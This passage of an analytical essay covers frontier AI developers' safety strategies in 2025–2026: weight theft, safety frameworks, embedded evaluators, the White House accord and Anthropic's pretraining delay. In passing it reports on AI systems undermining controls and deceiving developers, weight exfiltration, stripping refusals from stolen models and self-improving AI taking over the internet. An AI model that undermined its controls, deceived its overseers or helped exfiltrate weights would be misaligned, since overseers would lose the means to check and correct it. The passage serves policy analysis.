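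SSI has come closer than most developers to keeping its methods secret, since for its first two years it had no model on sale for rivals to query. But i-scoop notes that Daniel Gross, one of its founders, went to Meta, and that the engineer Shahar Papini left to help start a company that verifies what AI models have done. In August 2026 机器之心 reported unconfirmed rumours that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model go on learning after its training ends, and linked the rumours to SSI. If the rumours were right, they gave competitors a hint about where to look before SSI had published anything. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* likewise said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

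### Theft of weights

A rival or a government may also steal what it can't learn otherwise. Stolen weights are worth more than a stolen paper because the thief gets a finished model and can run it without the developer's filters and remove its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

The size of a model's files offers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabit a second, copying it takes about 93 days, which leaves time to notice the theft. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4. These limits don't protect a training recipe, which might be short enough to send in an email.

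People with permission to use the weights can leak them too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no way to get them back.

Guarding a model's weights is probably the easiest form of secrecy for a careful developer to justify, because it has fewer drawbacks than other kinds. The developer can still publish safety research, report what its models can do and let outsiders test them. But guarding the weights only keeps that model out of other hands and doesn't stop anyone from building a similar one.

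### Secrecy by law

Governments can restrict the spread of methods across a whole country's industry, which no single company can do. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The exemption is realistic, because no government can recall a paper that people around the world have downloaded. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but it does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs. Foreign competitors could therefore still query those models and train their own on the answers.

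## Does setting an example change what other developers do?

A developer that can't keep its methods from less careful rivals can still try to make those rivals more careful. Dario Amodei believes Anthropic does this through what he calls a race to the top. In his September 2026 essay, he described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

### How the race to the top should work

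Amodei made the fullest case for the idea two months later, in his second essay. He thinks a careful company can change the rest of the industry in several ways. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once somebody publishes it. Good practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and favourable press coverage, so competitors have a reason to match them. A company that publishes detailed analyses of its risks also helps the public oversee AI. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody organises it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

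This mechanism can work even if rivals don't care about safety, because a company will copy a precaution if not having it keeps driving away engineers or customers.

Amodei's main example comes from recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Whenever such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this.

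That is plausible, since engineers have been far more likely to leave OpenAI or DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. But Amodei names no practice and no company in the example, so others can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that it gives rivals a false impression of why candidates choose Anthropic. Candidates who want a job there need to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that mattered little to their decision. A rival that adopted the practice to attract candidates might drop it if it found that higher pay attracted them better. It might also do just enough to satisfy a job candidate, who sees much less of a company than an employee does.

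There is better evidence that published risk analyses improve oversight. After METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, several people called for new regulation, even though Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. Rivals have also copied safety techniques that improve their products, but pressure to take costly precautions has to come from staff, customers or the public.

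Amodei also admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to stay true to its mission, and he thinks its record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes.

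### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks offer a better test than recruitment stories, because one company went first and the dates are public. A framework sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or similar weapons. If a model reaches that threshold, the company has to meet a higher standard for protecting the weights and guarding against misuse.

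| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 |

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve was Chinese, although Z.AI had promised in May 2024 to publish a framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, did publish one in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.

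METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. xAI's framework lacks three.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | In xAI's? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Yes |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |
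| Protection of the weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 | Yes |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | No |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | No |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 | No |

The least common elements include some of the most inconvenient. Every company promises safeguards on its released models, but a third don't say when they would stop developing a model. A company that tests its model less thoroughly is also less likely to find a reason to stop.

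Frameworks with the same elements can still differ a great deal. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique. That argument is harder to make under OpenAI's fixed baseline. Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also cover AI that automates AI research. xAI commits itself to very little, because it describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

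Independent ratings show a wider gap between companies than METR's list of elements does. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, graded companies on their overall safety practices. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI, Z.AI and DeepSeek a D. Meta's framework had every element that METR looked for, so a company can evidently publish a complete framework and still be rated below the leaders.

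Companies can also lower their standards in response to one another, through the same documents that spread good examples. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the decision. Anthropic also changed its policy in 2026.

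### Did the others follow Anthropic or their governments?

The order of publication doesn't show that Anthropic's policy caused the others. METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and that the first company, which was Anthropic, piloted one that September. Many of the people involved already knew one another. Paul Christiano, whose research centre METR grew out of, had worked at OpenAI with Amodei. The idea might well have reached OpenAI through these connections even if Anthropic had published nothing.

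Governments were also pressing companies before Anthropic acted. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) describes how the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven American companies in July 2023 to make sure their products were safe before release. That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for its summit at Bletchley Park.

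The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, probably had the largest effect. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish frameworks in time for a further summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed ones, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. Meta published its framework on 3 February and xAI published a draft on the 10th. Microsoft and Amazon also published theirs that month. If these companies had mainly been responding to lost recruits, they would have had no reason to all publish in the same fortnight.

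But the governments needed something to ask for, and at Seoul they could point to three working examples. The commitments they obtained had much the same structure. Companies would set thresholds, test for them, and hold a model back if its risks couldn't be reduced enough. Most likely, METR and Anthropic helped establish what a framework should contain, Anthropic's example moved OpenAI and perhaps Google DeepMind to act sooner, and government pressure at the summits got most of the other companies to publish, which example alone could not easily have done.

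Parts of the frameworks have since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and to comply with that framework. The company still chooses the thresholds, but it now breaks the law if it ignores its own policy. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't keep using a framework once their model has passed every threshold in it.

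Smaller companies escape some of this. Lawfare notes that California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a company can raise billions of dollars without having a model on sale, as Safe Superintelligence did.

### Nine hours in September 2026

The second test of the race to the top began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm behind the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He concluded that developers needed to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

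Anthropic itself committed to using embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work among bank staff in a similar way. METR, an outside evaluator, had already worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Continuous access was new, and it makes it harder for a company to choose what an evaluator sees.

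The heads of rival companies responded almost at once. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei published the essay.
- **11 a.m.** Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".
- **12.30 p.m.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". He also promised that outside evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI.
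- **7 p.m.** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed work.

Musk's reply is the best evidence that the essay changed anyone's position, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman was already moving that way. In an interview the day before, he had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

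Employees had acted even earlier, in July 2026, when 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included Amodei and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. By September, the chief executives therefore had staff at both rival companies asking for much the same thing.

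The companies also had political reasons to agree. The Hugging Face incident had frightened people, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and some members of Congress wanted to pass a law immediately. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Amodei had written in June that he was encouraged to see Anthropic's peers adopt positions it had held for years. They may have done so because of what Anthropic did, or because the dangers had become harder to deny. His essay probably affected when they spoke and the words they used more than what they thought.

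Seventeen days later the federal government turned part of Amodei's proposal into an industry agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

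The accord followed the same pattern as the safety frameworks. One company committed itself to a practice, and a government then persuaded others to accept a broader and weaker version of it. This took eight months for the frameworks, from Anthropic's announcement to the Seoul summit, and less than three weeks for outside evaluation, from Amodei's essay to the accord. The accord's signatories promised only to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which falls well short of giving them an employee's access.

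### What the companies did next

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic thinks evaluators should be independent experts who hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating three weeks later.

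OpenAI followed in November with a pilot, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
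| Known staffing | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Agreed separately for each assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The evaluators at OpenAI will do serious work. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would show in their written reasoning. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and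 will decide for itself what to investigate within that run.

But the terms fall short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so a worried employee can't raise a concern in confidence.

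Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the effect of any redactions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these rights as an essential part of the agreement. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, so readers of either company's assessments should at least learn when something important is missing.

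After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety staff, Korbak wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's pledge. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved lists.

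Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He is least convinced by Goodfire's part, which looks to him like contract work because its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. If OpenAI sees it that way, it now aims to meet the weaker accord rather than Altman's stronger promise.

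Google, Meta and xAI seem to have announced nothing comparable, but the accord is starting to affect them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring someone who visits only occasionally. Whether these companies allow anything like employee access will show how far Anthropic's example reaches beyond its closest competitor.

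The agreement to slow down has achieved less, and it set no limit on anyone's pace. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their essays and posts were an attempt to capture regulation or an election stunt. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, but on the day its leaders signed the agreement it also launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

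### Pressure does not reach everyone

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that competition can make AI safer. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a solution, its rivals have to find one too. But he points out that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Anthropic often cites its framework as a success for the race to the top, but Meta took 17 months to publish one, which Adler thinks is not very fast for a race.

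The delay is more serious because capabilities spread quickly. Open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind the leading closed ones on most measures. If a developer matches a leading model in eight months, but a precaution designed for that model takes 17 months to reach them, they could have the dangerous capability without the precaution for nine months.

The company slowest to follow the example also matters more than the average one. In the earlier invented example, one developer has a 1% risk and four have a 10% risk. If the careful developer's example brings three of the four down to 1% but the last ignores it, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 35.0% to 13.5%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the last company. Making the other four perfectly safe would lower the total to 10%, while halving the last one's risk would lower it to 8.7%.

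The usual forms of pressure are also weakest against such a company. Most Chinese laboratories don't compete with Anthropic for staff, so they lose no recruits to it. Customers who choose a model because it is cheap or has few restrictions won't reward precautions. No Chinese company has signed the accord, and Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was reconsidering how fast to move.

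Adler concludes that a race to the top needs a law that raises the minimum standard every developer has to meet. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of claiming otherwise, and Amodei largely agrees. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

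A good example makes a safety law easier to pass, because legislators can require something that a company has already shown to be practical. California did this with safety frameworks. But voluntary progress can also be used as an argument against a law. After the accord, Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the job as done. A careful developer that wants its example to lead to legislation therefore has to keep saying that the example isn't enough, as Amodei did when he called the accord a start.

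### One leader, two races

Mowshowitz's objection applies even if every rival responds to Anthropic's example. He reads Amodei as admitting that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety. Other companies then copy some of its precautions, but they also hurry to match its models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is still woefully inadequate, so for him the added precautions don't justify the faster race. A company could also set an example from second place, which would add less to the pressure on everyone else.

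Amodei answers that a leader has more influence, but the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI had the stronger model, GPT-4, and still produced its own framework within three months. METR, which had proposed the idea, builds no frontier models. So a practice can spread even if its first adopter isn't in the lead.

In 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and the heads of three rivals answered Amodei within nine hours. OpenAI had evaluators at work about two months after its chief executive promised them. That was somewhat faster than in 2023, but it came after a frightening incident, a petition from the companies' own staff and an agreement at the White House. No one can say how much of the extra speed came from Anthropic's market position.

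Mowshowitz and Amodei also disagree about how good the precautions are. If today's best practices can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Amodei believes, then persuading others to adopt them is worth speeding up AI development considerably. Otherwise, rivals that match Anthropic in every respect will reach dangerous capabilities sooner and still lack adequate safeguards. METR's reviews give some support to the second view. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in the summer of 2026, but both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on how fast the next models would arrive.

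## What does one developer achieve by holding back alone?

Anthropic's best-known example to other companies is its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. The most demanding part was a promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, having decided that it could no longer make it alone.

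### What Anthropic stopped promising

The old policy required a stricter set of protections each time a model passed a capability threshold. Anthropic described the early sets in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time its models needed those protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what anyone else does. It also lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should adopt, which it does not promise to follow by itself.

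The lists differ most for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep searchable records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish reports on the risks. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

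Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that one developer's care does not make the field safe. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated the remark.

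In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave some practical reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had acted slowly. More capable models would also need some protections that one company could not provide alone. The think tank RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for the later stages, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

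Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published, non-binding safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It has also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

### What depends on competitors

Anthropic did keep some promises to hold back, but made them depend on what its rivals do. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets them out:

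| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it does |
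| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, so the promises may matter quite soon.

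Neither promise to delay covers the most worrying situation, in which a less careful rival is close behind. One promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, which it would not have in that case. The other, to match its competitors, applies only if they all have strong protections, so a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. The promise that depends on a lead may not last long either, since CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but it hasn't promised to do so.

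OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. OpenAI starts from a fixed set of requirements and may relax them after a rival's dangerous release, but only if it first judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival.

The clause in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is broader and vaguer. The company presents its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The clause can apply before a rival releases anything dangerous, and it lists no steps like those in OpenAI's.

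Suppose a careless company releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons. OpenAI could lower its safeguards, as long as they stayed above that company's level. Google DeepMind could decide that its own protections no longer achieve much and drop some of them. Anthropic would keep the protections against such weapons that it already uses, because it has committed to those unconditionally, but it would not have to wait for the stronger ones it recommends to everyone.

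### Do such clauses let the least careful company set the standard?

If every developer ties its precautions to those of its rivals, the least careful one has the most influence. A second company can use the first one's lapse to justify relaxing its own rules, and a third can then point to both. OpenAI's promise to keep its precautions above its rival's level slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

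In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Other critics were angry about how the company had described the old policy. One of them, in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it.

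Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and wrote the essay, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments and thinks they were a mistake. Karnofsky (2026) expected people to be upset and accepted that it had been easy to believe Anthropic was binding itself permanently. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

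A better argument for the change is that a company is more likely to report a danger if it loses nothing by doing so. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. This could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

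The weakness of this argument is that the old commitments did work when Anthropic could keep them without too much difficulty. Anthropic says they led it to develop better filters against biological misuse, and that it introduced the required protections in May 2025 without an unreasonable burden. It could have kept strict promises for dangers it knew how to handle and made only its promises about harder ones conditional. To some extent it did, since its unconditional list still includes those filters. But rivals and governments now know that Anthropic will revise a commitment that becomes too burdensome, so they have less reason to rely on the next one.

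### Who gains if a careful developer stops?

The case against stopping alone is that somebody worse will finish first. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this with rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping then lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, unless it changes what the others do.

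Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful developer continues, 60% if it stops and the others carry on, and 90% if everyone stops. If the others all follow its example with probability q, and otherwise all carry on, then stopping gives a 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) chance of a good outcome. This exceeds 80% only if q is above two-thirds, and few people would think it that likely that every rival would follow.

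But a developer can stop temporarily. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that ends if the others don't join. The company would stop its capability research, or at least its largest training runs, and move those staff to alignment work and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Suppose a failed temporary pause slightly reduced the company's lead and lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%. The sum becomes 0.9q + 0.78(1 − q), and the pause is worth trying if q is above one-sixth.

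These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about pausing. Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Its supporters believe that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and warn the press and governments. Alexander prefers to keep open a plan in which the better companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides with those who would stop, but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical differences are smaller than they look.

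Any company can believe it is the careful one, which is a problem for both Alexander's plan and Dearnaley's arithmetic. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), published on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares Alexander's plan with that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. The two plans differ greatly in tone, but in both a group decides that it is good and should therefore speed up. If five companies each think their own chance of success is 80% and everyone else's is 60%, all five will race, and most of them must be wrong.

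The arithmetic also assumes AI is a race with one winner, whose care decides the outcome for everyone. In the earlier example with five developers, any of them could cause a catastrophe, so finishing first protected nobody. Dearnaley's version is closer to the truth if the first company to build very powerful AI could use it to stop the harm done by other developers' AI. The evidence so far suggests such protection would leave serious gaps.

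### The six-week delay

Anthropic held back a little on its own in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

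Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it.

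Some critics found the offer almost insulting. Before the announcement, the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposals to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure. He imagined that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six of them would add only 84 days.

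### How much time does this buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the measures into its computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A separate analysis, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), used the group's model to estimate how the waits would affect when superintelligence arrives.

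| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | Delay until nearly all white-collar work can be automated (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, then use what they learn in the large run. To postpone dangerous capabilities by anything like six weeks, the company would also have to stop much of that research.

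The waits have a limited effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, a team using the old model does 28 days' worth of unaided work. The new model would have let it do that work in 12.7 days, so the wait delays the team by only 1.3 days. If the new model instead made research four times as fast, the work would have taken seven days, and the delay would be seven days. Waits therefore matter more as the gaps between models grow, and the delays from successive waits add up.

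These estimates depend on some generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60–90 day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. His figures for the 14-day wait assume that the developer keeps it up throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development, but Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment and only for models that advance the frontier. The figures are medians from very wide ranges of outcomes. Gould and Bostock's results support Lifland's only weakly, because both analyses rely on the same group's model and would share any mistake in it.

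A delay at Anthropic also doesn't necessarily delay a dangerous capability worldwide by the same amount. Suppose Anthropic would reach the capability on 1 June and a rival would reach it on 11 June. If Anthropic slows down by four weeks, it gets there on 29 June, but the rival still gets there on 11 June, so the world gains only ten days. The other 18 days delay only Anthropic. The benefit would be larger if the rival depended on Anthropic's discoveries or on answers from Anthropic's models, since the rival would then slow down too.

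In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, even the 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year if it were applied as a general rule.

### What else a delay can buy

A few days' postponement would still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks well. Better security must be in place before the new weights exist, because nobody can recover stolen weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to projects such as alignment. If they stay there, their reassignment may matter more than the delay.

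The waiting period also gives Anthropic practice at applying such a rule. It will find out, for example, which uses of a model count as capability research and how much the wait disrupts other work. Lifland counts this as a benefit, since a rule that one company has already tried is easier to impose on others.

The market's first reaction weakens the claim that investors punish restraint. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading proves little, particularly so soon after a stock market listing, and the delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The shares could fall if a longer pause drove customers away.

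Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. Outside evaluators with access to training plans could settle the question, so there is good reason to have them in place before a company announces a pause.

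### What would a binding rule require?

Amodei's five principles for legislation would extend some of these practices to every frontier company:

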